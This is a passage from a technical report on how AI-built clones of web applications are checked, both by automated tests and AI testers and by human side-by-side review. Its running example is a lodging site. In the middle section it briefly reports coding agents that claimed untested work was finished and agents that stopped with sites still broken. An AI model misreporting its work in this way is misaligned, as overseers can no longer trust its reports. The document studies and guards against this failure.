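- Submitting the form adds one booking with the chosen listing, dates and number of guests.
- The site refuses dates that overlap an existing booking.

Checking agents test every claim by operating the interface and reading the database behind it. To test the claim about submitting the form, an agent would fill it in, press the button and then query the bookings table. Other agents repair what fails. An environment moves to the next stage when at least 95% of its claims pass and it has no open blocker, so up to 10 claims out of 200 could still fail.

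The rule about blockers matters more than the percentage, because every failed claim counts the same toward the 95%. A failed claim about dates could ruin most of the tasks, while one about profile pictures might affect none. The result therefore depends heavily on how the agents classify the failures.

Passing the automated checks is good evidence that the flows in the specification work, because the agents inspect the stored data as well as the screen. But it isn't evidence that a real product has the same flows, since these environments, like EchoStay, don't copy a particular product.

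### Whether each task is possible

When an agent fails a task, the task may be impossible or the agent may have made a mistake. Pandya and colleagues distinguish these cases with a white-box check, in which a checking agent operates the interface, reads the source code and queries the database.

Suppose a task asks for a cabin for seven guests. The task is impossible if the code shows that the booking form accepts at most six, or if the database shows that no cabin holds seven. If the agent finds no such obstacle and can complete the booking itself, the task is hard but possible and should stay. The agent has to use the interface as well as read the code, because a function can exist without any button that leads to it. Pandya and colleagues found this fault in EchoForge, their imitation of a code-hosting site.

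Other checks test whether the people and items in a task exist in the database, whether the request is plausible and whether its difficulty matches the work. The agents assign each failure to the part that needs repair, which may be the database, backend, interface, task wording or verifier. They are not allowed to make a task easier just to raise the pass rate. The set is ready when at least 95% of the surviving tasks pass.

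A pass shows that an agent can reach the goal in the clone, but the real application may not allow it. If Airbnb required a two-night stay for a certain cabin and the clone didn't, a task to book one night would pass the check.

In the fourth *WebHarbor* stage, the coding agent looks for tasks that are too easy. It runs the natural search for each task and looks for the answer on the results page before opening any item. It removes answers that a title, a count or the sort order gives away, and checks that the results include enough near misses, such as a cabin without the requested hot tub.

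### Visual scores

Jin and colleagues draw up a blueprint of each program's windows, panels and controls before an agent writes the code. After each round of testing, they score the running program's visual fidelity by comparing it with the blueprint. If the score falls below a preset threshold, the coding agent receives specific corrections. Separate checks compare the arrangement of the interface so that repairs don't change the design, as might happen if an agent fixed a broken menu by replacing it with a row of buttons.

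"Fidelity" here means closeness to the blueprint. The programs are new designs with no original, so a high score is not evidence that they resemble a product in use. An auditor who receives a visual score for a clone should ask which images the score is based on. The screenshot comparison in Wang and colleagues' pipeline is more useful for checking a clone against the real product, but it requires screenshots of that product, and a still image cannot show what happens after a click.

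### Trial runs by an agent

In a trial run, an agent operates the program through the screen, as an agent being tested would. Jin and colleagues run the same test cases on up to three versions of each program, so the versions' pass rates are comparable. One agent writes the cases from the program's manual, giving each a starting state and visible checkpoints. Another carries them out by mouse and keyboard, with up to 50 steps per case.

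The pass rate, the share of cases passed, averaged 91.5% across the 182 programs, so some programs in the collection still had failing cases. Jin and colleagues limit the effect of these failures by building tasks only from functions that passed.

Wang and colleagues use trial runs to filter tasks. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times. The verifier scores the stored result, and a second model judges the final screenshot. If every attempt scores zero on both measures, the researchers discard the task as probably impossible. If a task gets full marks on both measures straight away, it is probably trivial, and they keep only a sample of such tasks. If the two scores disagree, they send the verifier back for revision. The trial runs removed 1,278 tasks, leaving 32,112 in the final collection.

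A successful run is strong evidence that a task works if the verifier is right. A failed run is harder to interpret. If developers discard every task that one model fails, they will probably lose some sound but difficult ones, and the remaining set will favour that model's strengths. Pandya and colleagues avoid this by using the white-box check to decide which tasks to keep, so a valid task stays even if GPT-5.4, the model that supplies their training examples, cannot do it. They send failed runs back to the checking agents, which look for faults in the environment, the task and the verifier.

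### Separating the builder from the checker

These checks are only as reliable as the agent that runs them. Aggarwal and colleagues' coding agents sometimes reported untested work on sandboxed programs as finished. They speculate that an agent loses track of its remaining work after hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Their remedy is a creation-audit loop.

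A creation agent writes the set-up scripts, starts the program and corrects errors. It must also provide evidence, such as screenshots of the running program and logs from the scripts. An audit agent judges this evidence against a checklist, and it can inspect the scripts or start the program itself. If the creation agent reports that a program is ready but the screenshot shows a set-up wizard, the audit agent relies on the screenshot. The creation agent then fixes the problems, and the loop repeats.

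The two agents can use the same tools and files, and differ only in their instructions. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether the auditor should be a different model from the builder. For ten programs, they compared audits by the model that had built the environment with audits by another model. Both kinds of audit found all the critical issues. The other model found an average of 2.1 more issues per environment, mostly of low to moderate severity.

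In one case, the builder's own model accepted the patient data in OpenELIS, a laboratory program, as realistic. The other model read the script and found that the values were written directly into the code, although the comments cited the WHO and CDC.

Ten programs is a small sample, and the comparison is stronger evidence for using a different model than for separating the roles. Unless someone compiled an independent list of faults, "all the critical issues" can only mean those that at least one audit found.

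Pipelines that write software from scratch vary in how much they separate building from checking. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, the development and testing agents communicate only through files, and the testing agent judges the running site. Pandya and colleagues divide the work among builders, verifiers, triagers (which group faults with a common cause) and fixers, so that no agent is the only judge of its own work. In Cao and colleagues' pipeline, the model that writes the application also writes its test. The *WebHarbor* coding agents check much of their own work, and people judge it separately.

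Using a separate testing agent protects against careless or overconfident reports, but it doesn't add any information about the real product. A testing agent that works from the planning agent's documents will usually repeat that agent's mistakes.

### Defining correct behaviour in advance

Most of these pipelines build a site and then look for faults in it. In *AutoWebWorld*, the finite-state machine defines correct behaviour before the site exists. A simple machine for booking a cabin might have four states: form empty, dates chosen, guests chosen and booked. It would specify that the "Reserve" button leads to "booked" only from "guests chosen".

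A program can use the machine to work out which sequences of actions should reach a goal before anyone opens the site, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether a replay on the finished site went correctly. In a golden-path test, the model that wrote the script makes that judgment.

This defines correctness precisely, but only relative to the machine. If the machine's designer leaves out "guests chosen", the site can still follow the machine perfectly and every replay will succeed. A site can also pass these checks without looking like the original. *WebHarbor* compares several generated versions of Amazon and finds that AutoWebWorld's has the site's broad features but a different main banner and product layout.

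### What the checks compare the clone with

A check can find a fault only where the clone differs from the check's reference. Most of these checks use a reference that the builder or another agent in the same pipeline produced, such as a specification, script, blueprint or frozen database.

Several pipelines use the real application, but mostly at the start. The *WebHarbor* agents study the live site in stage 1, Wang and colleagues' planning agent collects documentation and screenshots, and Cao and colleagues record an agent using the real app. Later checks mostly compare the clone with plans, tasks and scripts based on that material. If the first observation was wrong, the plan will probably be wrong too, and a clone that follows the plan will pass these checks.

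Two exceptions are Wang and colleagues' testing agent, which uses real screenshots where it has them, and the second AI system in Xie and colleagues' pipeline, which compares each clone with material captured from the source site.

| Check | Question that a pass answers | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | Does the site start and serve its main pages? | The builder's list of pages |
| Browser test of controls | Does each listed control do what the plan specifies? | The planning agent's documents, and real screenshots where available |
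| Golden-path test | Does the intended route complete the task and satisfy the verifier? | A script, in some pipelines by the same model that wrote the site |
| Restart test | Does a stored change survive a restart? | The clone's state before the restart |
| Reset test | Does every run start from the same data? | The clone's frozen seed database |
| Claim check | Do the specified pages, data changes and rules work? | Claims from the builder's specification |
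| Feasibility check | Can an agent complete the task in this clone? | The clone's code, database and interface |
| Visual score | Does the program still match its design? | The design agent's blueprint |
| Trial run | Can an agent do the task through the screen? | The environment's verifier or checkpoints |
| Audit of evidence | Is the environment in the condition that the builder reported? | A quality checklist |
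| State-machine replay | Does the site follow the defined states and moves? | The state machine from which agents built the site |

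## Defects that automated checks let through

Most automated checks compare a clone with material from its own pipeline, so they routinely miss certain kinds of defect. Human inspectors found many such defects in finished clones. Experiments in 2026 also measured how often AI testers find faults in web applications, which is evidence about whether an agent could take over the inspection.

### How a faulty clone passes its checks

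A test exposes a misunderstanding only if the person or program that wrote the test did not share it. Suppose a lodging site has 100 rules and the builder gets ten wrong. A tester who independently misreads one rule in ten will misread about one of those ten and notice the other nine errors. If the tester is the same model working from the same notes, it may misread all ten, and every test will pass. Real pipelines probably fall between these extremes. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* describes VeriEnv, a system in which one coding agent builds each clone, looks for bugs and repairs them.

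Existing tests can also lead a separate tester to mistake a fault for correct behaviour. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Focalboard, an open-source program for project boards. When a user shares a board with a colleague, the board should appear in the colleague's sidebar, but a bug keeps it out. The researchers examined four AI agents that had to find faults in board sharing, and all four reached the empty sidebar. Two recognised the bug and fixed it, and GPT-6 Astra went on to other bugs without comment. Claude Opus 5 decided that the empty sidebar was intended, because the program's unit tests (small automated tests of its code) specified no change there.

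A script covers only the situations its author thought of. Suppose a booking form may receive free or taken dates, an allowed or excessive number of guests, and a signed-in or signed-out user. A golden-path test tries one of these eight combinations. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*. They had a model read short descriptions of 101 web applications and write 2,377 tests, each with steps for a user and an expected result. A second model judged that these covered 575 of the 647 tests people had written for the same applications, or 88.9%. Many of the 72 missing tests concerned results the descriptions did not spell out, such as a confirmation message or an update that should persist.

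Other faults get through because a test checks only the immediate response to a click. In a lodging clone, a "Hot tub" filter might change colour and reload the page but return the same cabins as before. A test that checks only for a highlighted button would pass. To catch the fault, the test would need a list of the cabins with hot tubs to compare with the results.

*GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a defect "near" if it shows on the screen where the user triggers it and "far" if it appears only on a later screen. The Focalboard bug is a far defect. Nothing looks wrong to the user who shares the board, and seeing the bug takes nine steps and two accounts.

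A clone can closely match the screenshots it was built from and still differ from the real site. VeriEnv takes its screenshots from Mind2Web, a dataset published in 2023, so its clones may reproduce pages that companies have since redesigned. When its coding agent looks for bugs, it compares the clone with the same screenshots, which cannot reveal a redesign. The agent is also told to fill the database with realistic data and use pictures from Unsplash, a stock-photo site, so the content may be plausible without resembling the original's.

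Checks for plausible content have the same weakness. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* uses four GPT-4 agents to find faults that take some understanding of a site to notice. One looks for placeholder text, negative prices and descriptions that contradict their titles. Another flags any item whose details differ between pages, so it should catch a cabin that costs $120 on one page and $140 on the next. But if the original site added a cleaning fee at checkout and the clone consistently left it out, neither agent would flag the missing fee.

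Some defects remain because an agent stopped early or never ran the check. VeriEnv tried three coding tools and found that two, Claude CLI and OpenHands, often stopped while the site was still partly broken or lacked the code for inspecting its data. Aggarwal and colleagues fixed many omissions in their sandboxed environments by prompting the creation agent, whenever it stopped, to reread its guidelines and checklists and complete whatever it had skipped.

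An agent may also test software without looking at what the user sees. Yao and colleagues gave two agents a browser but removed the instruction to test with it. One agent opened the browser in 2 of 200 tasks and the other in 6. They read code, ran commands and sent HTTP requests instead, and both fixed fewer bugs than when told to test with the browser. An auditor who reads that an agent "tested" a booking page should find out whether it opened the page in a browser.

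### What people found in finished clones

In a pilot study of 26 AI-built sites, the *WebHarbor* team found visual or image-file defects in 13 and broken or shallow interactions, including unresponsive buttons, in 14. The paper does not report how many sites had both kinds of defect, but at least one must have, because the two counts add up to 27. Depending on the overlap, between 14 and 26 sites (54% to 100%) had at least one kind.

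Even the lower figure is high, but the pilot provides little evidence of how much harm the defects did. The team's account gives no severity ratings, so a dead button on a help page counts the same as a dead "Reserve" button. It also omits how many defects each site had and which automated checks the site had passed, so readers can't work out how often a particular check misses a defect or which check to improve first. The team writes that human reviewers readily identify such problems, but it does not estimate how many the reviewers missed. The pipeline may also have improved since the pilot.

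The VeriEnv researchers published a more detailed evaluation. They recruited four graduate students with a background in computer science. Two students rated one set of 15 instances and the other two rated a second set of 15. Each instance consisted of a clone, one task and the task's verifier. The students tried each main function of the clone and marked it as working, broken or not applicable. They then rated the clone's appearance from 1 to 5.

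| What the students rated | Result |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 100% working |
| Forms | 100% working |
| Login | 95% working |
| Sign-up | 94% working |
| Filters | 88% working |
| Search | 81% working |
| Appearance | 4.7 out of 5 |

The coding agent had already tested and debugged these clones in a browser, so it had either missed the broken searches and filters or failed to repair them. The students probably saw only the sites that became usable environments. Of 136 candidates, 39 did not, often because the agent had failed to produce a working start-up script or to generate tasks.

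Many tasks need several functions to work. An agent might have to sign in, search for cabins near a lake and filter the results for a hot tub. If the three functions failed independently, the share of clones that could support this task would be 0.95 × 0.81 × 0.88, or about 68%. The share could be as high as 81%, the rate for search alone, if the failures were concentrated in the same clones, or as low as 64% if no clone had more than one of them. So between 19% and 36% of the clones could not support the task, even though the average clone scored 4.7 for appearance.

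These rates are rough because, with only 30 instances, a single clone changes a rate by more than three points. The true figure for search could easily be ten points higher or lower. The researchers also report a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, and is calculated as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two raters each answered yes 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of items by chance, and a kappa of 0.61 would mean they agreed on about 93%. The reported kappa is for yes-or-no judgments, which the students made about tasks and verifiers, so agreement on whether a search worked may have been different.

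The evaluation did not test whether the clones matched the real sites. According to the paper's appendix, the students received the clone's address, the task and the verifier's code, but no link to the original. A clone earned the top mark of 5 for appearance if it had no more than two very minor visual issues and its layout resembled a real website. A clone of CarMax, the used-car dealer, could therefore earn a 5 without looking much like CarMax. The students may have known some of the originals, but their instructions did not ask for a comparison.

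The "not applicable" option also hides missing features. Students were to choose it when they found no login form, even if the real site had one, so a missing login would not count as broken. The function rates therefore measure only how well the clones' existing features worked, and the clones may lack others.

### How well AI testers find defects

An AI tester that explores a site freely might catch many of the defects that a fixed script misses. Studies of such testers usually report recall (R), the share of known defects that the tester finds, and precision (P), the share of its reports that are correct. F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high.

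*WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 web applications written by Lovable, an AI service that builds sites from a description. People wrote a checklist for each application and found that 448 of the 1,750 total items failed. Each model had to write its own checklist from the original description, then operate the site and mark every item as a pass or a failure. GPT-5.1 had the best F1, an average of 26.4% across applications. It found a third of the known defects, and about a quarter of the defects it reported were real.

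Deciding what to check was much of the difficulty. No model's checklist covered more than 66% of the items that humans listed. The models covered about 80% of the items on basic functions but only 40% to 54% of those on constraints, which are rules that a description often leaves unstated. In the paper's example, two people must not be able to reserve the same meeting room for overlapping times. A lodging clone needs the same rule for its cabins.

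When Kong and colleagues supplied the human checklist, GPT-5.1's recall rose to 63.4%, but it still missed more than a third of the defects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 more than doubled, from 21.9% to 49.2%, the highest with the checklist. The models tended to pass an item when they found no clear evidence of failure, and they sometimes classified slow pages as broken. These models are about a year old. The applications were also unusually faulty, because the annotators revised any that had fewer than three defects.

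Newer models do better, though results from different benchmarks are hard to compare. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 102 applications written by Claude Opus 4.6, with a summary of each application's features. The agents explored the applications by writing browser scripts. Claude Opus 4.7 found the most known bugs, about 43% on average. GPT-5.5 found 39%, more than twice as many as GPT-5.4.

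In the same study, bug reports were more accurate when the tester ran the application. Claude Opus 4.7 still found 36% of the known bugs when it only read the code, but just 11% of its reports were correct, compared with 38% when it used the browser. A builder acting on the code-only reports would spend most of their time on faults that don't occur.

In a study published in October 2026, Yao and colleagues restored one real bug in each of 200 open-source web applications. An agent received the code, the running application and a request that named only an area of the product, and had to find and fix the bug. The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, succeeded in 59.0% of tasks. Five agents that had scored between 35.0% and 51.5% tried again with a description of the bug, and all scored about 96%.

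The difficulty was therefore in finding the bugs. According to the run records, agents on average reached the feature containing the bug in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. In about a third of the runs that reached the right feature, the agent either did not trigger the fault or did not recognise it. In a smaller test on 40 tasks, three agents did better with 40 minutes than with 20, but did not improve further with longer limits.

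*GUITAR-Bench*, published in November 2026, reports the highest recall. Ten of its 20 applications are open-source projects, and the other ten are CUA-GYM's AI-built imitations of products such as Gmail and Notion. The researchers derived 26 common fault patterns from 3,595 real bug fixes and had a model plant matching faults. They then ran the same steps on a clean copy and a faulty copy of each application, and kept the 95 faults whose symptoms appeared only in the faulty copy.

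The seven testing agents saw only the faulty copy, and their recall ranged from 6.3% to 72.6%. The best, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, missed 26 of the 95 defects, although it had reached nearly all of them. More steps helped agents cover more of an application, but they still failed to trigger some faults or accepted a wrong result as correct.

None of these testers had an original to consult, so they had to rely on general expectations about software, which work best for faults that look wrong in any application. Yao and colleagues chose bugs that any user would agree needed fixing. But a preset guest count looks sensible to anyone who has not seen the original, so recall for such differences is probably lower than these figures suggest.

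The figures also don't show that people would have done better. When Hong and colleagues compiled their list of known bugs, people tested the applications first, and AI agents then found a substantial number of bugs that the human testers had missed. Human annotators reproduced each reported bug before adding it to the list. Hong and colleagues do not report how many bugs came from each source, but the agents' discoveries are good evidence that one human inspection also misses defects.

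### Whether an audit agent could replace the human comparison

If the main problem is a missing reference, a developer could give the audit agent access to the real application. A strong agent, separate from the builder, could then perform the same steps in the clone and the real application. At least part of the comparison would then not require people.

Agents judge software well when they know what should happen. To grade repairs, Yao and colleagues gave another agent written steps to follow in the browser, with explicit conditions for passing. In the test for the target bug, the agent passed an average of 99.8% of the correctly repaired applications and 0.2% of the buggy ones over three runs. An agent comparing a clone side by side with the original software could see the expected result of any step it was able to perform in the original.

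Results also depend on which model does the testing. In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 wrote applications and tested its own work. It often reported its own clicking errors as application faults, and it abandoned 48.8% of features after repeated failed repairs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the testing, Qwen3.5 abandoned 12.1%, and the finished applications scored better on an independent test. A more capable tester can still raise false alarms. In a separate trial with ten small applications, the researchers' testing agent caught the planted fault in all 20 checks of the broken versions, but it also wrongly reported faults in 5 of 20 checks of the working versions.

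These results do not cover the hardest part of an audit, which is deciding what to test. The grading agent in *SWEeper-Bench* followed steps that led straight to the bug, while an auditor has to come up with those steps. An agent that never tries to book taken dates will not discover that the original site refuses them, even with both sites open. The agent must also separate the differences that matter from many harmless ones, because a live lodging site shows different cabins, prices and advertisements from day to day. If it reports every difference, someone else still has to find the two or three that matter.

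Automated checks also have limited access to the original site. The *WebHarbor* coding agents explore live sites in a browser, so they can often reach public pages. But bot detection blocked a large share of live tasks in the same team's experiments, and the most important steps of a booking require a login and a payment. A person can sign in with their own account and solve a CAPTCHA, but has little advantage over an agent at the payment page, because either would have to pay for a cabin to continue.

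A recording can get around some of these limits. Someone booking a real trip could record each screen, and an agent could later compare the clone with the recording. Xie and colleagues' second AI system already compares clones with captured material. But a recording shows only what that person did, so if they never chose dates that were already booked, the agent cannot learn from it how the original responds.

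An experiment could settle much of this. It should use originals that anyone can run freely, such as the open-source program Focalboard, so that researchers can install them, reset them and read their databases. Coding agents would write clones of these programs, and the researchers would then plant further differences using the method from *GUITAR-Bench*. Some of these differences should look sensible, such as a missing step or a changed limit, because a tester without the original is least likely to notice that kind.

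Four groups would then audit the same clones for the same tasks:

- agents without the original
- agents with the original
- people with the original
- agents with the original, followed by people who receive the agents' reports.

A separate panel would reproduce every reported difference and rate its severity without knowing who had reported it. The researchers could calculate recall for the planted differences because they would know the total. For naturally occurring differences, they could only pool the reports, which would leave out anything that every group missed. They should also record false alarms, time and cost.

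The gap between the first two groups would show how much a reference helps an agent, and the last group would show what people still add. If people found almost no further blockers, the main remaining reason for human comparison would be access, and a second round on commercial sites with logins could measure how much access matters. If people kept finding blockers in programs that the agents could operate freely, better access alone would not make the agents sufficient. For now, the best tester in *GUITAR-Bench* missed more than a quarter of the planted defects, which is a good reason to keep a person in the comparison wherever a missed blocker would change a test's result.

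## Comparing the clone with the real application side by side

In a side-by-side comparison, a reviewer performs the same steps in the clone and the real application and records the differences. The students who rated clones for *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* did so without an original to compare against. A side-by-side record adds the original's address and a second column of observations, and much of the work is making the two columns comparable.

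### Fixing the reference

A commercial website can look different tomorrow or on another person's computer, so the reviewer has to write down which version of the original the clone should match before recording any differences. *WebHarbor* uses the term "snapshot contract" for the record its coding agents make of their first visit. Besides the details listed earlier, this record includes the time zone, the page the agents actually reached and a copy of the page's code. A human reviewer needs to record the same details for their own visit, along with the type of account they used.

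| What to fix | What to record | A false difference this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The day and hour of each visit | The original has sold out of dates that the clone still offers |
| Language and region | For example, US English and US dollars | "03/04" means March 4 on one site and April 3 on the other |
| Time zone | The setting in the browser and in the account | A late-evening message carries the next day's date |
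| Screen size | The window's width and height, and the zoom level | A menu folds behind an icon only in the narrower window |
| Account type | Guest or host, new or established, and its history | A welcome screen appears only for a new user |
| Saved evidence | Screenshots, page code, addresses and a screen recording | The original changes, and the clone appears to have been wrong all along |

The reviewer should set the window to the size that the tested agent will use, which was 1280 by 1000 pixels in the *WebHarbor* experiments. In a larger window, the reviewer may see a filter panel that the real application hides behind a button at the agent's window size.

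Accounts take the most preparation. Each *WebHarbor* site has four ready-made users with histories such as saved items, past bookings and payment methods. A reviewer's new account on the real site has none of these, so the two wishlist pages would differ even if the clone were perfect. The reviewer can remove much of this difference by first saving two cabins on the real site. These can be different cabins from the ones in the clone, but they should match them in whatever the steps depend on, such as a limit of four guests.

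WebHarbor's *Contributor Guide* requires builders to submit screenshots as evidence that the clone resembles the real site. The screenshots are a useful starting point, but the reviewer should still visit the original, because a builder who overlooked a step will have no screenshot of it.

### Performing each task in both applications

Starting with the real application works best, because a reviewer who has just used the clone may expect its sequence of screens and skim past an extra one in the original. The reviewer then resets the clone and performs the same task there. At each step, they write down the controls on the screen, the application's response, the next screen, and what remains after they reload the page.

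The list of controls should include their preset values, because a difference in the preset guest count, for example, appears only in this part of the record. Controls missing from the clone are harder to notice, so the reviewer can list the original's controls first and then look for each one in the clone.

The application's response includes error messages, changed totals, greyed-out buttons and long delays. Reloading the page shows whether the application has stored a change or only displayed it. For example, a heart icon may fill in when someone saves a cabin, even if the application hasn't stored the change. The reviewer can also check the clone's database. Reviewers can't access the original's database, so the nearest substitute is to sign in on a second device. This is a stronger test than reloading because a page can keep a change in one browser without sending it to the server.

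WebHarbor's *Reviewer Guide* turns much of this into a checklist. The reviewer first confirms that the clone loads and resets exactly, and sends it back at once if either check fails. They then open the clone and the real site side by side and compare the order of the page sections and the general look. They also check the images on at least three detail pages and click every main navigation, category and footer link. To test the functions, they register an account, log out and in, try at least three searches, add and remove items, submit forms and open five or more detail pages.

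Reviewers can answer many of the guide's questions about function from the clone alone, such as whether search results make sense or whether a change persists on the next page. A clone with a preset guest count would pass these checks. The guide also has reviewers walk through every task in the clone, but it does not tell them to repeat each task on the original, where they would find the extra step. An audit meant to show that the two behave the same way should add that second run.

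Looking at matching screens is a poor substitute for using both applications. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated phone apps, seven annotators saw matched material from real and simulated apps and had to pick the real one or answer "undecided".

| Material | Judgements | Undecided | Picked the real app | Picked the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still screenshots | 510 | 46% | 44% | 10% |
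| Sequences of the app in use | 255 | 36% | 55% | 10% |

The annotators identified the real app more often when they saw it in use, which suggests that some differences are visible in an app's behaviour but not in a still image. When they gave a definite answer, they were right more than 80% of the time, so the simulations were good but still recognisable. The annotators only had to pick the real app, not describe how the two differed.

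*APPSim-Bench* also maps which pages lead to which in a real app and in its simulator. The simulator leaves out pages that the tasks do not need. On pessimistic assumptions, the paper estimates that these omissions account for at most 4.28% of measured success. A reviewer can draw a smaller map of the same kind from the step records. It could show, for example, that the original has a route from the cabin page to the host's profile and the clone has none.

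### Leaving the planned route

The planned route shows how the two applications behave when the user makes no mistakes. The reviewer should then submit empty forms, enter invalid values, go back, cancel and sign in as a second user. *WebHarbor*'s coding agents try some of this in the clone, but they often have to guess how the application should respond, which a reviewer can check in the original.

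Invalid values are most informative when they are just outside a limit. If a cabin sleeps four, five guests is a better test than five hundred, because a clone may have a general maximum without applying each cabin's own limit. Other useful tests are a check-out date before check-in and a search with one word misspelt. The WebHarbor guide for reviewers lists "fake forms" among the faults that coding agents produce most often. These are checkout forms whose button does nothing, or which succeed whatever the user enters. The guide also describes a search for "Boston Celtic players" that found nothing because the clone required every word to match.

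The back button can lose the user's choices or repeat an action. The reviewer should press it after choosing dates, to see whether the dates remain, and after sending a message, to see whether the application sends it again. To test cancelling, the reviewer should close a half-finished form and check that nothing has changed, then undo a saved change, such as a new wishlist entry.

Testing with a second account shows whether a change reaches everyone it should. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a cancelled meeting, which has to disappear from both people's calendars. The auditor should also use the second account to check that private information stays hidden. If a guest copies the address of a private conversation, an unrelated user who opens it should not be able to read the messages.

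Trying every deviation at every step would take too long, so the reviewer can concentrate on the steps where the original stores something or applies a rule. A difference there is most likely to change a test's result. When testing the original, they should choose inputs that would do no harm if the site unexpectedly accepted them.

### Example: asking a host a question

The record below is a made-up example involving a lodging site and its clone. The reviewer checks the flow in which a guest chooses dates and asks the host about parking. They use one guest account and one host account in each application, with the same window size, language and time zone. On the real site, the host is a colleague with their own listing, so the test message does not bother a stranger.

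| Step | Real application | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. As the guest, open a cabin that sleeps four | The page has photographs, a calendar, a guest control and a dark green "Message host" button | Same controls, but the button is light green |
| 2. Choose June 12 to 14 | The total covers two nights and a cleaning fee | Same |
| 3. Set the number of guests to five | An error states the limit of four, and "Reserve" turns grey | No error appears, and "Reserve" still works |
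| 4. Set the number to two, open another page and go back | The dates and the number of guests remain | Same |
| 5. Press "Message host" and submit the empty form | An error appears and no message goes out | Same |
| 6. Ask "Is there parking for two cars?" | The question appears in the conversation | Same |
| 7. Reload the page, then open the guest's inbox | The conversation is still there | Same |
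| 8. In a second browser, sign in as the host and open the inbox | The question is at the top, marked unread | The inbox is empty |

The lighter button is a harmless visual difference because it is legible and has the same function and position as the original. The reviewer notes it and moves on.

At step 3 the clone shows no validation error, but the reviewer should press "Reserve" in the clone before deciding how serious this is. The clone may check the limit on the next page, in which case the agent still gets a warning, only later. If the clone instead stores a booking for five people, it lacks the rule altogether. As with any discrepancy, the severity then depends on the tasks.

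The fault at step 8 would be easy to miss because everything works from the guest's side, and the message survives a reload. A golden-path test that signs in only as the guest would pass, and so would a verifier that checks only for the new message in the database. But an agent that has to read and answer the question as the host could not complete the task.

### Turning a finding into a repair

A coding agent will make the repair, so it needs a request it can follow without having seen the original. Nous Research, an AI company, publishes testing instructions for its Hermes agent that include a suitable format. For each problem, the tester records the address, the steps to reproduce it, the expected and actual behaviour, any browser console errors and a screenshot. In a clone audit, the expected behaviour should come from the original, with a date and saved evidence, whereas most software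 testing takes it from a specification or the tester's judgement.

For step 8, the request might read as follows:

- Location: the host's inbox, in the version of the clone built on June 3, starting from the seed state.
- Steps: sign in as the guest, open the cabin and send the host a question. In a second browser, sign in as the host and open the inbox.
- Expected: the question is at the top of the host's inbox, marked unread. See the recording of the original from June 3, 10:20, New York time.
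- Actual: the host's inbox is empty, and reloading it makes no difference. The question does appear in the guest's inbox.
- Affected tasks: every task in which a host reads or answers a message.

The request describes behaviour and leaves the code to the agent. Reporting that the guest's inbox works helps narrow the search, because the clone has evidently stored the message and the fault is probably in how it builds the host's list.

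After the repair, the reviewer resets the clone and repeats steps 6 to 8 with a different cabin and a different question. Repeating the original example would be a weak test, since the coding agent might have added that one message to the host's inbox without fixing delivery. The reviewer then answers as the host, checks that the guest receives the reply, and confirms that an unrelated host sees neither message. Finally, they repeat related flows that worked before, because repairs can cause new faults. Pandya and colleagues' repair agents undo a change if it breaks something else.

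In *WebHarbor*, contributors choose the sites, set out what each clone must do and guide the coding agents that build it. Designated reviewers then compare the clone with the target site, carry out the tasks and turn the defects they find into repair requests. After the agents make the repairs, the reviewers retest the affected flows and continue until they approve the site, usually after two or three rounds. Their written reports give a pass or fail for visual fidelity, function and each task, with screenshots for visual fidelity and a list of faults for function.

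The project also gives reviewers instructions for a coding agent to help them work through the checklists. The agent can save them time by clicking through links and collecting screenshots. But a reviewer who also lets the agent compare the clone with the real application has replaced the human check with another automated one.

### Recordings as a reference

A reviewer does not always need the live application. For *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah and colleagues first recorded people using each target application. A coding agent then turned the recordings into a specification for the interface, the backend, the database and a script that fills the database from a description of an imagined user. The email clone, for example, holds the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with project threads and calendar invitations that are consistent with each other.

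The first version of a clone typically had buttons that did nothing, missing edge cases, and contradictory state changes. People reviewed it and sent comments to the agent, which revised it. After typically three to five rounds, the team had a clone "whose surface behavior matches the recorded human trajectories". The team made six environments this way, for email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling.

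Recordings work well for applications with private accounts because only one person has to sign in and perform the steps once. Every reviewer can then consult the same recording, even after the company has redesigned the product. Recordings also capture the order of the screens and the response to each click, which separate screenshots do not.

The comparison is weaker when the reviewer uses the same recordings that the coding agent used to build the clone. The agent wrote the clone to reproduce those sessions, so agreement with them is partly guaranteed, and the recordings don't show how the real application responds to actions that nobody tried. A team can reduce this risk by withholding some recordings from the agent and using them only for review. These should include mistakes and abandoned attempts as well as successful tasks.

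The standard that Awadallah and colleagues report is also limited to surface behaviour, because a recording cannot show what the application stored.

### Limits of the original as a reference

Pandya and colleagues give three reasons for not training agents in live private applications: actions have real consequences, the application can't be reset, and some of its state is hidden. A human reviewer faces the same problems, but they are far easier to manage over a few careful visits than over thousands of training runs.

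**Steps that cannot be completed.** The reviewer should decide before the session where to stop. The checks that Awadallah and colleagues place on their agents are a useful starting list. Besides registration, checkouts and messages, they cover real logins, public posts, changes to subscriptions or stored data, sensitive identity details and the final steps of a booking. A person can safely do some of these, such as signing in to their own account or writing to a colleague. But unless someone has a genuine trip to book and record, the reviewer cannot pay for a cabin and can compare the two applications only up to the payment button. The confirmation page, the receipt and the cancellation rules then remain untested, and the record should say "not compared" for them, because an empty cell could be mistaken for a match.

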